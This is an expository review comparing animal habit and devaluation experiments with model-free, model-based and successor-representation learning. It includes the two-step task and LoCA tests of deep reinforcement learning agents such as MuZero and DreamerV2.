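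Turner and Balleine combined devaluation with a specific prediction about which lever rats would press. They trained 20 rats to press two levers for sucrose pellets. One lever earned pellets only during a steady light and white noise, and the other only during a flashing light and clicks. An aversion to the pellets did not reduce pressing in extinction, but did once pressing earned pellets again. Even in extinction, the rats mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal. They had clearly learned which lever went with which signal, so general confusion cannot explain their insensitivity to devaluation.

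A rat that wants pellets would match the lever to the signal even without a habit, so matching can be evidence of habit only when the rat no longer wants pellets.

A second experiment, with 23 rats, produced both results in the same animals. In the last three training sessions, one of the signals led to food on only half of its presentations. After the aversion treatment, rats pressed the matching lever less than controls during the unreliable signal, but as much as controls during the reliable one. Bouton's group had found the same effect of predictability by comparing separate groups of rats.

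The second result makes the case for habit much stronger. The rats pressing during the reliable signal had the same aversion to the same pellets as when they pressed less during the other signal. Turner and Balleine suggest one remaining alternative, that illness may have spoiled the taste of the pellets while the rats were working to relieve hunger. But this would have to be true of one lever and not the other. Another weakness is that the control rats received harmless saline, so they had not been ill.

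### Checks for an insensitive result

An insensitive result is good evidence of a habit only if the experiment passes most of these checks, and the last three provide the positive evidence that the basic test lacks:

- Every subject, and not just the average one, wants the outcome less at the time of the test. A free choice between the outcomes shows this better than a rating does.
- The subject can still tell which action earned which outcome. With people, the experimenter can ask; with animals, this requires a treatment that makes the action sensitive again.
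- There is no other reason to respond, such as food to take home, a wish to please the experimenter or having nothing else to do.
- The measure could have detected a drop. Subjects responded often enough beforehand, the score allows for differences in their usual rates, and the study was large enough to distinguish a small effect from none.
- The same devaluation reduces responding somewhere else, either in subjects with less training or in another action by the same subject.
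- The response is specific to its trigger, so that each signal still brings out the response trained with it.
- If the subject has to choose between an old response and a new one, the old one appears under time pressure, fades when there is more time, and depends on practice.

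## What do model-free, model-based and successor-representation learners predict?

Reinforcement learning theorists specify exactly what a learner stores and how experience changes it, so they can calculate what the learner will do when an outcome gains or loses value. A model-free learner stores the long-run value of situations or actions. A model-based learner stores which situations lead to which, and calculates values from that knowledge. A successor-representation learner stores a prediction of how often it will visit each state, and separately stores how rewarding each state is. All three can behave identically throughout training and still respond differently to a later change.

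### Calculating a value

The current state is s and the next is s′. The reward for being in s is r(s), and the value V(s) is the total discounted reward the learner expects from s onwards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

The standard model-free method is temporal-difference learning. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write its update in essentially this form:

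δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

After moving from s to s′, the learner adds the reward it just received to the discounted value it has stored for s′, then subtracts its old estimate V(s). The result is the prediction error, δ. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It stores only one value per state, and it doesn't need to predict s′ because it has already reached s′ when it updates V(s).

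A model-based learner uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = r(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the learner's estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Σ sums over all possible next states, and max_a selects the action with the highest total. The learner estimates T and r from experience and solves the equation when it has to choose. Solving it takes a lot of computation. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations* that the work in each pass grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

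For the successor representation, fix the policy and let T be a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under that policy. Let r and V be the lists of rewards and values for all the states. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, writes the values as a sum and regroups it:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r

The term Tr gives the expected reward one step ahead, T²r the reward two steps ahead, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. The bracket contains no rewards at all, only predictions about where the learner will go. That bracket is the successor matrix M:

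M = (I − γT)^-1 and V = Mr

The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for a learner that starts in s, with later visits discounted. A learner can acquire M without knowing T, by applying the temporal-difference rule to visits instead of rewards:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

M(s, ·) is the row of M for state s, and 1_s is a row of zeros with a single 1 in position s. With M stored, the learner finds the value of s by multiplying the reward in each state by the expected number of visits to that state and adding up the results. This is almost as quick as looking up a stored value, but it takes more memory. For a problem with six states, M has 36 entries, while a model-free learner stores only six values.

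### Two paths and two kinds of change

Carvalho and colleagues use a small example that distinguishes all three learners. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. The other states give no reward, and each run ends at state 5 or 6. The discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

With α = 1 and all values starting at zero, the model-free learner learns that V(5) = 10 on its first run from state 1. On the second run, it moves from state 3 to state 5 and sets V(3) to 10. It sets V(1) to 10 on the third run. The value moves back one state per run, and V(2) becomes 1 in the same way.

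The model-based learner stores the individual steps and computes V(1) = V(3) = V(5) = 10. The successor learner's row for state 1 contains one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5, so V(1) = 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. Both compute V(2) = 1. Every learner now prefers state 1, so their choices can't distinguish them.

The learners then retrain starting only from states 3 and 4, so they don't revisit state 1 or 2. In reward revaluation, the two final rewards swap, so state 5 becomes worth 1 and state 6 becomes worth 10. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same but the transitions swap, so state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. In both cases, state 2 becomes the better starting point.

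The model-free learner learns the new values V(3) = 1 and V(4) = 10. But it updates a state's value only when it leaves that state, and it has not left state 1 or 2 since the change. V(1) is still 10 and V(2) is still 1, so it chooses state 1 and gets the smaller reward in both cases.

After the rewards swap places, the successor learner learns the new rewards in states 5 and 6. Its row for state 1 still correctly predicts a visit to state 5, so V(1) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Likewise, V(2) = 10, so the learner switches to state 2 immediately. If the transitions swap instead, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 to 5, the learner corrects its rows for states 3 and 4, but its row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5. It therefore computes V(1) = 10, even though it has V(3) = 1 and state 1 leads only to state 3.

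The model-based learner updates its estimate of the rewards r in one case and of the transitions T in the other, then recalculates its values from scratch and gets them right in both cases.

| V(1) and V(2) | After training | After the rewards swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Model-free learner | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
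| Successor learner | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Model-based learner | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

These failures follow from what each learner stores, so adjusting the learning rate doesn't remove them. Russek and colleagues checked this in simulated mazes over a wide range of settings. In one test, which followed the logic of latent learning experiments, a successor learner explored at random and was then placed repeatedly at a newly rewarded spot. It took the shortest path there on its first test. But when a barrier blocked its usual route and it learned of the barrier only from the adjacent square, it still headed for the barrier.

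An ordinary devaluation experiment is a case of reward revaluation: it changes the value of a pellet but not how pressing the lever leads to it. A rat that pressed less afterwards could therefore be using a successor representation, without planning. The same is true of the rats in Tolman and Gleitman's T-maze. The lesion studies don't rule this out either. Russek and colleagues propose that the dorsomedial striatum holds values computed from a successor representation and the dorsolateral striatum holds ordinary cached values, which would produce the same double dissociation.

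A successor-representation learner has only partial knowledge of what its actions lead to. It represents outcomes separately from their values, as Shea and colleagues require of goal-directed control, but it predicts only where its usual behaviour ends up, not the steps in between. The usual contingency degradation procedure does not test for knowledge of those steps, even though it changes what leads to what. Rats keep pressing while the free food arrives, so a learner with cached predictions can correct them from direct experience.

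### When new rewards call for new choices

In policy revaluation, a change in rewards alone makes a different choice best further along the path, and the successor learner can fail to adapt. Suppose state 4 offers a choice between state 6, worth 1, and an extra state 7, worth nothing. A trained learner always goes to 6, so its row for state 2 contains no visits to 7. The experimenter then places the learner in state 7, where it finds a reward of 20.

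The model-based learner recomputes the choice at state 4 by taking the larger of 1 and 20, so V(2) = 20. The successor learner multiplies the new reward by zero expected visits, so its V(2) is still 1. It picks state 1, worth 10, and never reaches the states where it could correct this estimate. Some exploration in training would help only slightly. If the learner had gone to state 7 a tenth of the time, V(2) would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, which is still less than 10.

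Russek and colleagues simulated a learner that recomputes M from up-to-date knowledge of single steps. Recomputing M solves transition revaluation but not this problem, because the table T used to compute M gives the probability of each move under the old policy, including the old choice at state 4.

### What people do after each change

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people on all of these changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the first experiment, in which participants watched two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the second and third stimuli of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

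A purely model-free learner should fail both versions, and a purely model-based one should do equally well on both. A mixture of the two would partly succeed, to the same degree on each version. Carvalho and colleagues report that people adjusted to both changes but did significantly better when the rewards had changed. A successor representation combined with some model-based calculation would produce that difference.

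A simpler explanation was that people plan but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, whose task included a policy revaluation condition, simulates such a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Policy revaluation can test this explanation because the only new information concerns rewards, so a planner that learns rewards quickly should have no trouble. In Momennejad's second experiment, where participants made their own choices along the way, they did significantly worse after policy revaluation than after reward revaluation, and about as well as after transition revaluation.

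This is good evidence against unequal learning rates but weaker evidence against planning in general. A planner short of time might skip the branches it had rejected before, and would then overlook state 7 for much the same reason as the successor learner. It is also unclear how people would learn a successor representation. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have mostly assumed the one-step update given above without testing it. In one alternative, each new event also corrects the predictions for states visited earlier in the same run. That would speed up training, but it would not help in these experiments, because retraining starts partway along the path.

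### Replaying old experience

A learner with only cached values can pass all of these tests if it also replays stored experiences, as in Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture. The learner stores each experience as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Between real choices, it draws records from memory or generates them from a learned model, and applies the temporal-difference update to each as if it had just happened.

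After the rewards have changed places, the model-free learner has V(3) = 1 and V(4) = 10, but V(1) is still 10 and V(2) is still 1. If it replays its old memory of moving from 1 to 3 with a learning rate of α = 0.5, the prediction error is 1 − 10 = −9, so V(1) drops to 5.5. Replaying the move from 2 to 4 raises V(2) to 5.5. After a second replay of each, V(1) is 3.25 and V(2) is 7.75, so the learner now prefers state 2 without having gone back to either starting point.

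Replaying old memories can also introduce errors. After the transitions have changed, replaying a move from state 3 to state 5 would push V(3) back towards 10. Russek and colleagues therefore had their simulated learner draw recent memories more often. For policy revaluation, replay also has to update each state using the best action now available rather than the one the learner took at the time. After the new reward appeared, their learner drew 10,000 memories to correct its successor representation and then found the right path.

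With too little replay, Sutton's version behaves like any other model-free learner and fails every test, while the version with a successor representation still passes reward revaluation. An experimenter could tell the two apart by shortening the rest period before the test or filling it with a distracting task. Time pressure at the moment of choice should impair a learner that plans then, but not one that has already finished its replay.

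An extinction test withholds the devalued food, but the rat can still replay memories between the aversion treatment and the test. Some apparently goal-directed pressing might therefore come from cached values that changed through replay before the test. Such a rat still relies on its knowledge of what pressing produces, because replay needs a memory of the pellet that followed the press, but it uses that knowledge earlier than the usual description of goal-directed action implies.

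### Which controller is more certain?

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that if the brain has both a planner and a store of cached values, the one with the more certain estimate controls a given action. In their model, a rat has to press a lever and then enter the magazine to get food. Each controller estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to food, along with the variance of that estimate. The rat acts on the estimate with the lower variance.

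One new observation about the food changes the planner's estimates for every earlier action at once, whereas cached values change one step back at a time. The planner is therefore more certain early in training. But its calculations are imperfect, especially when there are too many branches to explore, so Daw and colleagues add some noise for every step of search. More training doesn't reduce that noise. Cached values need no search, so after enough experience they become more reliable than the planner's estimates.

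Some invented figures show how control can change hands. Let n be the number of relevant training trials. Suppose that limited evidence gives the planner a variance of 0.2/n and the cache a variance of 0.4/n, and that evaluating the lever press takes one extra step of search, which adds 0.005 to the planner's variance:

planner: 0.2/n + 0.005

cache: 0.4/n

After 10 trials these come to 0.025 for the planner and 0.04 for the cache, so the planner controls pressing, and devaluation would reduce it. After 100 trials they are 0.007 and 0.004, and the cache is in control, having taken over at 40 trials. Magazine entry is one step closer to the food, so the 0.005 does not apply, and the planner stays in control however long training lasts.

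Their actual model also assumes that the task may change, so old evidence gradually loses relevance and n can't grow without limit. A rat with two actions and two foods gets less experience with each action. If that keeps n below 40 for each action, pressing never becomes a habit. In their simulations, overtrained pressing of a single lever became insensitive to devaluation, but magazine entry stayed sensitive, as did pressing in the two-action task.

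This principle explains several findings, including the lasting sensitivity of Colwill and Rescorla's rats. It also fits the finding that overtrained rats whose usual food changed for a session became sensitive again, because an unexpected change makes old evidence less relevant and should favour the planner. Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence on magazine entry is thinner. In the overtrained rats they cite, the effect was significant only when they pooled several lesion groups.

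The model doesn't explain why interval schedules promote habits, because it treats training as a series of separate choices, with no ratio or interval schedules. It also leaves unclear why Holland's rats became insensitive to devaluation when two responses earned the same food, since they too had to divide their experience between two actions.

Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting a devalued food matters because it makes the model-based system's estimate of the food's value more certain, and so helps that system control behaviour in place of the model-free one. Their one risky prediction is that, if this is right, rats with a damaged model-free system should press less without needing to taste the food again. On Balleine and Dickinson's account of incentive learning, those rats would need to taste it as much as any others.

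### Habits without stored values

A habit need not contain any value, although Daw and colleagues equate habits with cached values. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a computational model in which an action grows stronger only because the animal has recently performed it. This is close to Thorndike's second law, that repetition strengthens a response, without the law of effect. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues add that James, Hull and more recent psychologists also described habits in ways that fit poorly with reinforcement learning.

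A simple rule of this sort is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[x − H(s, a)]

where H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in state s, and x is 1 if the animal has just done a there and 0 if it has done something else. Reward does not appear in the rule. It matters only indirectly, because an animal that wants food will repeat whatever brings food, and the repetition then builds the habit.

Both theories make the same prediction for an extinction test, because devaluing the pellets elsewhere changes neither cached value nor habit strength. Their predictions differ once the action starts to produce the devalued outcome. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) explains that if habits depended mainly on value, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them. Suppose a press has a cached value of 10 and a habit strength of 0.9, α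 is 0.1 for both, and pressing now brings food worth nothing. After 20 more presses, the cached value has fallen to about 1.2 and the habit strength has risen to about 0.99.

Adams found in 1980 that rats insensitive to devaluation press less once the disliked pellets return. This could reflect cached values, or the taste of the pellets may have brought back goal-directed control, which then suppressed the habit. A fairer test would use rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex or the dorsomedial striatum, which removes sensitivity to devaluation. These rats should still learn, slowly, to stop pressing for food that disgusts them if their habits consist of cached values, but should keep pressing if their habits consist of repetition alone.

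The older results on training are hard to explain by repetition alone. The number of rewards seems to matter more than the number of presses, and ratio schedules produce faster pressing but fewer habits. A supporter of the repetition theory has to argue that sparser rewards and ratio schedules strengthened goal-directed control enough to outweigh the extra practice.

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed in 2012 that habits are instead sequences of actions that the animal has joined into a single unit. A goal-directed process may start the sequence, but each action then triggers the next without the animal evaluating the states it passes through. One public review of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists features of habit that Balleine and Dezfouli emphasised in 2019, including rapid execution, movements that hardly vary and the "chunking"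 of actions.

An experimenter can test this idea by changing the situation in the middle of a sequence. For example, a person might practise pressing a left key and then a right key. In the test, after the person presses the left key, the screen unexpectedly shows a different picture, for which the left key is correct and equally well practised. Cached values and habits built by repetition are both tied to particular states, so either theory predicts that the person will press left again. Someone carrying out a learned sequence would instead quickly press right.

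The simplest version of the sequence account does not easily explain magazine entries. If pressing the lever and going to the magazine had become one unit, both should be insensitive to devaluation after long training. In the overtrained rats that Daw and colleagues cite, pressing continued while magazine entries fell, though this result has the statistical weakness already mentioned. The unit may consist of several presses in a row, without the visit to the magazine.

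### The two-step task

Devaluation gives each subject one critical test, at the end of training. Researchers can use the two-step task to look for model-based learning on every trial. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) first used a version in which a person chooses between two abstract pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to coin box X on 70% of trials and to box Y on the other 30%. For picture B, the percentages are reversed. The probability that each box contains a coin drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

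Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose you choose A, end up at Y by the less likely route, and find a coin. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner credits Y and switches to B, which usually leads there. If it now estimates that Y pays a coin 60% of the time and X pays one 50% of the time, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 coins and B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

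The model-free score is the overall effect of reward on repeating a choice. The model-based score is the interaction between reward and transition, meaning how much more reward encourages repetition after a common transition than after a rare one. Suppose someone repeats their choice on 80% of trials after a common transition with a coin and 55% after one without, and on 60% after a rare transition with a coin and 65% after one without. After common transitions the coin adds 25 points, and after rare ones it takes away 5, so the interaction is 30 points. The average effect of reward is 10 points. (Gillan and colleagues estimated both scores by logistic regression, which follows the same logic.)

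A high model-based score doesn't prove that someone plans. The transition probabilities never change, so a successor learner that kept a separate prediction for each picture would also switch to B. Some model-free learners with a richer memory can imitate the pattern too.

Gillan and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts sensitivity to devaluation. In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online alternated between two such games, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. They then had ten more trials in each game without seeing any results. A goal-directed person should stop paying to play for the worthless coins.

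Sensitivity to devaluation was the number of responses in the valuable game minus the number in the worthless one. Scores clustered around 0 and 10, so most people either carried on as before or stopped playing the worthless game completely. Sensitivity was about 1.3 responses higher for each standard deviation increase in the model-based score (p = 0.004). The model-free score did not significantly predict sensitivity (p = 0.669).

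Failed devaluation is an unlikely explanation. When participants could collect coins freely from a display, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, and these choices were not significantly related to their sensitivity in the test. But a coloured border showed which coin each game offered, so participants could have decided to stop without using what they had learned about the pictures.

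The second experiment ruled out that shortcut. Another 95 people played a single game in which one box held gold coins and the other silver. In the last 50 training trials, the box whose coin would later lose its value paid out 90% of the time and the other box 10%. People came to choose the picture leading to the better box on 72% of trials. After that box's coin became worthless, they could respond to the change only by switching to the other picture, which required knowing where each picture led. Again, the model-based score predicted sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.0002) and the model-free score did not (p = 0.70).

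In the second experiment, the model-based score predicted sensitivity to devaluation even after the team controlled for how well people understood the instructions. This control matters because understanding also predicted sensitivity and might improve performance on both measures. The correlation therefore supports the usual view that goal-directed control is model-based, or at least that it depends on some learner that keeps outcomes separate from their values.

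There is much less evidence that habits are model-free than that goal-directed control is model-based. If habits were cached values, we might expect people who relied more on model-free learning to be less sensitive to devaluation, but they were not in either experiment. Gillan and colleagues mention that model-free learning may have nothing to do with habits, as both the repetition and sequence accounts would lead us to expect. They also suggest that the model-free and model-based scores may reflect opposite ends of a single scale, which the model-based score measures better.

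The short training is another reason not to read too much into the missing correlation. Participants made about 200 choices in one sitting, whereas Hardwick's experiments used thousands of trials. Many of those who kept playing for worthless coins may have had no strong habit of any kind, and may never have learned where the pictures led.

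## Do deep reinforcement learning agents adapt when an outcome loses value?

In theory, a planner with a correct model of what leads to what passes every revaluation test. But deep reinforcement learning agents use neural networks to learn from experience, and the models they learn can be incomplete or out of date. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to find out whether such an agent changes its choices when an outcome loses value. The test is based on the experiments that neuroscientists use to detect model-based behaviour in people and animals.

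### Two end points and a one-way passage

The agent moves around an environment, and a run ends when it reaches T1 on one side or T2 on the other. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4, T2 gives 2 and everything else gives 0. The agent trains until its estimates settle, and it learns to head for T1 from most starting points.

In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every run close to T1, behind a one-way passage, and can't leave that area. It can learn that T1 has lost value, but it never finds the smaller reward at the end of a long trip to T1. In the third phase it can start anywhere again, and the experimenters check whether it now goes to T2 from the middle.

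Suppose both end points are 12 steps away and the discount factor is 0.97. Before the change, heading for T1 is worth 4 × 0.97^12, or about 2.8, and heading for T2 is worth about 1.4. Afterwards T1 is worth about 0.7, so the agent should head for T2 instead.

The design resembles the T-maze experiment in which Tolman and Gleitman shocked rats in one end box. The agent does act during the second phase, but none of its choices outside the passage has led to the smaller reward, and it gets no signal that anything has changed.

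LoCA is harder in one respect than an ordinary devaluation test, because the agent has to reverse its direction at every step of a long route, while a rat only has to press less. This makes it a test of policy revaluation, so a successor-representation learner that had nearly always gone to T1 would probably fail it.

The agent keeps learning throughout, so LoCA in this form cannot test a network whose weights no longer change.

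### Counting the training an agent still needs

During the third phase, the experimenters regularly pause learning and run test episodes from the middle. If f_i is the fraction of episodes in test i that reach T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests, then

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − f_i) × Δ

For example, if an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and succeeds in none of the episodes in the first test, half in the second and all in every later test, its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent whose choices have already reversed by the start of the third phase has a regret of zero.

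Van Seijen and colleagues first used a grid of 25 by 4 cells to test simple learners that store their estimates in tables. Q-learning and Sarsa are both model-free, and this version of Sarsa spreads credit for a reward over many earlier steps. The full planner learns a model and recalculates every value from it at each step. The table gives regret in thousands of steps, averaged over ten runs, with and without the first two phases.

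| Learner | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Planner that updates only the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Full planner | 7.29 | 0 |

The experimenters could not have identified the planner from its speed of learning from scratch alone. When they added an irrelevant variable that made its state space five times larger, its regret from scratch rose to 32.98, slightly worse than Sarsa's, but its LoCA regret stayed at zero.

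### Predictions that carry the old policy with them

A learner with a model can still adapt poorly when the reward changes. In the same grid, van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. LoCA regret rose from 1.68 with the one-step model to 24.87 with the two-step model and 34.77 with the five-step model. When learning from scratch, the five-step model had a lower regret than the one-step model (34.51 versus 42.98). Predicting further ahead sped up ordinary learning but removed the advantage of having a model once the reward changed.

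For example, an agent might learn to walk left in a corridor with T1 to the left and T2 to the right. Its one-step model records that a step right leads one cell to the right. Its five-step model records where the agent ends up after five steps, given its first step and its usual behaviour after that. If the agent first steps right, it then walks four cells left and finishes three cells to the left of where it started; if it first steps left, it finishes five cells to the left. The five-step model therefore predicts movement towards T1 whichever way the agent steps first, and contains no route to T2.

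The agent cannot correct these predictions in the second phase because it never leaves the area around T1. Each prediction is for taking one chosen action and then following the old policy, so the model still depends on the old policy even when that policy is no longer good.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero is a deep reinforcement learning agent that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by searching through a learned model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They defined T1 as reaching the top of the hill and T2 as stopping at the bottom.

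MuZero's LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps with its best settings and 2.46 to 6.12 thousand with the others in the comparison, against 7.30 thousand for Sarsa. With its best settings but without the first two phases, MuZero learned the task more slowly than Sarsa (15.21 against 12.55), so it had learned something useful from those phases. But an agent with an accurate model and good planning should have scored zero, and Mountain Car is far simpler than Go.

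The old policy may be part of the explanation here too. MuZero's model takes one action at a time, so unlike the five-step model, it does not inherently depend on what the agent usually does. But it learns from the agent's own experience, which contains little of what the agent rarely does. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards that would follow. When they removed the learned policy's guidance from the search, planning with the model failed completely in Breakout and in one of the control tasks, Lunar Lander. They did not change any rewards, but an agent in LoCA has to plan a route that its old policy seldom took.

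A second explanation is that MuZero learns from outdated value estimates. It stores each step with the value it estimated at the time, and later trains its value network towards these estimates. In the second phase of LoCA, the stored estimates for places far from T1 still reflect a reward of 4. MuZero can also rerun its search on stored steps with its latest network, which should update the estimates to the extent that its model is accurate.

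### From a score to a pass or fail

LoCA regret has the same flaw as testing a rat while its presses still earn the devalued food. It measures performance in the third phase, when the agent can walk to T1 and experience the smaller reward, so almost any learner will adapt eventually. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argue that a positive regret is therefore weak evidence about planning, because better exploration or a better representation would also lower it. The score also depends on the time limit and the exact starting positions. If moves are partly random, even a perfect planner will sometimes reach the wrong end point.

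Their revised test checks for the change during the second phase, while the agent is still training only near T1. The experimenters freeze all learning, start the agent from places across the environment and compare its average return with the best possible. An agent passes if it comes close to the best in both of the first two phases. If it never does well in the first phase, the test is inconclusive. In the 2020 study, the agent PlaNet could not solve Mountain Car, so it had no LoCA regret score either. The third phase is now only an extra check on whether the agent can learn the new task with access to the whole environment.

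Freezing the agent is cleaner than testing a rat in extinction, because the frozen agent learns nothing during the test.

Wan and colleagues gave the revised test to three tabular planners, in a version of the grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned the first phase about equally well. The only one to pass used a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. Another used the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in, so T1's loss of value never affected its estimates for states beyond the passage. The third updated randomly chosen states but used a two-step model, whose predictions still reflected the old policy.

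The planner that updated only its current state is essentially the one that had a regret of 1.72 in 2020. It looked almost ideal because it relearned quickly in the third phase. Quick relearning could also partly explain MuZero's regret of 2.24.

The two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and reached neither end point, rather than continuing to go to T1. Some invented values show how this can happen to the planner that updates only its current state. Suppose the cell just outside the passage has a stored value of 3.6, the cell behind it 3.5 and the one behind that 3.4, all left over from the first phase, while the first cell inside the passage has dropped to 0.9. From the cell just outside the passage, going back leads to a higher value than going in (3.5 against 0.9). From the cell behind it, going forward leads to the higher value (3.6 against 3.4). With learning frozen, the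 agent can move between these two cells until time runs out.

Sarsa earned more than either planner by continuing to T1 and collecting the reward of 1 there. An experimenter who counted only arrivals at T1 would have seen the planners' arrivals fall and might have called them sensitive to devaluation. Checking whether the agent switches to T2 avoids this mistake.

### Too many old memories, or too few

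Wan and colleagues then tested two deep agents that learn models from images. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience generated by its model, then acts from that policy. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners and hold it there. One target was T1, which had a one-way boundary around it.

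Both agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the reward changed, the team either kept the whole buffer or emptied it and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent passed under either condition. DreamerV2's predictions of reward across the environment showed that the two conditions caused different failures.

With the full buffer, the model learned from old memories in which T1 gave 4 as well as new ones in which it gave 1. A network trained to minimize its squared error on such a mixture will predict roughly the average. If a share p of its training examples from T1 are old, the prediction is

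4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

T2 still gives 2, so T1 looks better from equal distances until p falls below a third. In a later study, DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 for T1, the value an even mixture would produce.

After the buffer was emptied, the model correctly predicted a low reward at T1, but it also suffered catastrophic forgetting. The agent could collect new experience only near T1, and training on that experience alone overwrote what the network had learned about other places. The model lost its prediction for T2, so the agent had no reason to go there.

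Keeping old data can also slow learning about something new. According to *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an agent built on an earlier version of Dreamer struggled to represent a new object even after observing it for tens of thousands of steps.

Wan and colleagues built one learner without tables that passed, a version of Dyna, which learns partly from simulated experience. It represented states so that learning about one affected the predictions for only a few others. The original version, which planned from artificial states that never occur in the task, failed. When the team had it plan from stored states that it had visited, it came close to the best possible return on Mountain Car, even with half of the actions replaced by random ones. The equivalent learner with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried.

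### Forgetting only what is out of date

Emptying the whole replay buffer discards accurate memories along with outdated ones. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes deleting old memories only of places the agent has just revisited.

The agent first moves at random, and a network learns from this experience to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. Then, whenever the agent stores a new experience, it looks for stored experiences whose codes are close to the new one's. If that neighbourhood is already full, the agent deletes the oldest experience in it. In the second phase of LoCA, new experiences of T1 therefore replace old experiences of T1, while those of T2 stay in memory.

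With this buffer, a deep version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and in a small grid of images. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed. They train on sequences, so the team kept the old sequences but erased their outdated rewards. DreamerV2 then predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, as it had with a small ordinary buffer, but with the small buffer it had forgotten the reward at T2.

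In the small grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to passing for a while, when new memories of T1 outnumbered the old ones and the buffer still held memories of everywhere else. Their performance then declined as the rest of the old memories dropped out. Whether an agent passes can therefore depend on when the experimenter tests it.

Local forgetting relies on the newest memory of a place being the right one. It worked here in tasks where random movement was enough to explore the environment and only rewards changed. In the robot arm task, a target was about 25 actions away.

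In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) had the agent divide the environment into regions and learn a separate model, or at least a separate reward predictor, for each. When an unexpected reward appears in a region, the agent updates only that region's model or predictor. Ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again. Agents with separate predictors passed, and adapted faster than those with local forgetting. They did similarly well in versions with noisy rewards and a slippery area around T1. However, the method suits LoCA unusually well because it divides the environment by reward and always found the same three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else.

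These later successes limit what we can conclude from the 2022 failures. DreamerV2 failed with its usual memory but passed with a better one, so its planning method was good enough for this task. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also stress that LoCA is meant to diagnose one ability, not to benchmark general performance.

### What newer agents have shown

Two studies from 2026 tested DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on related problems. Both are relevant to why an agent with a model might fail to adapt, although neither lowered the value of an outcome.

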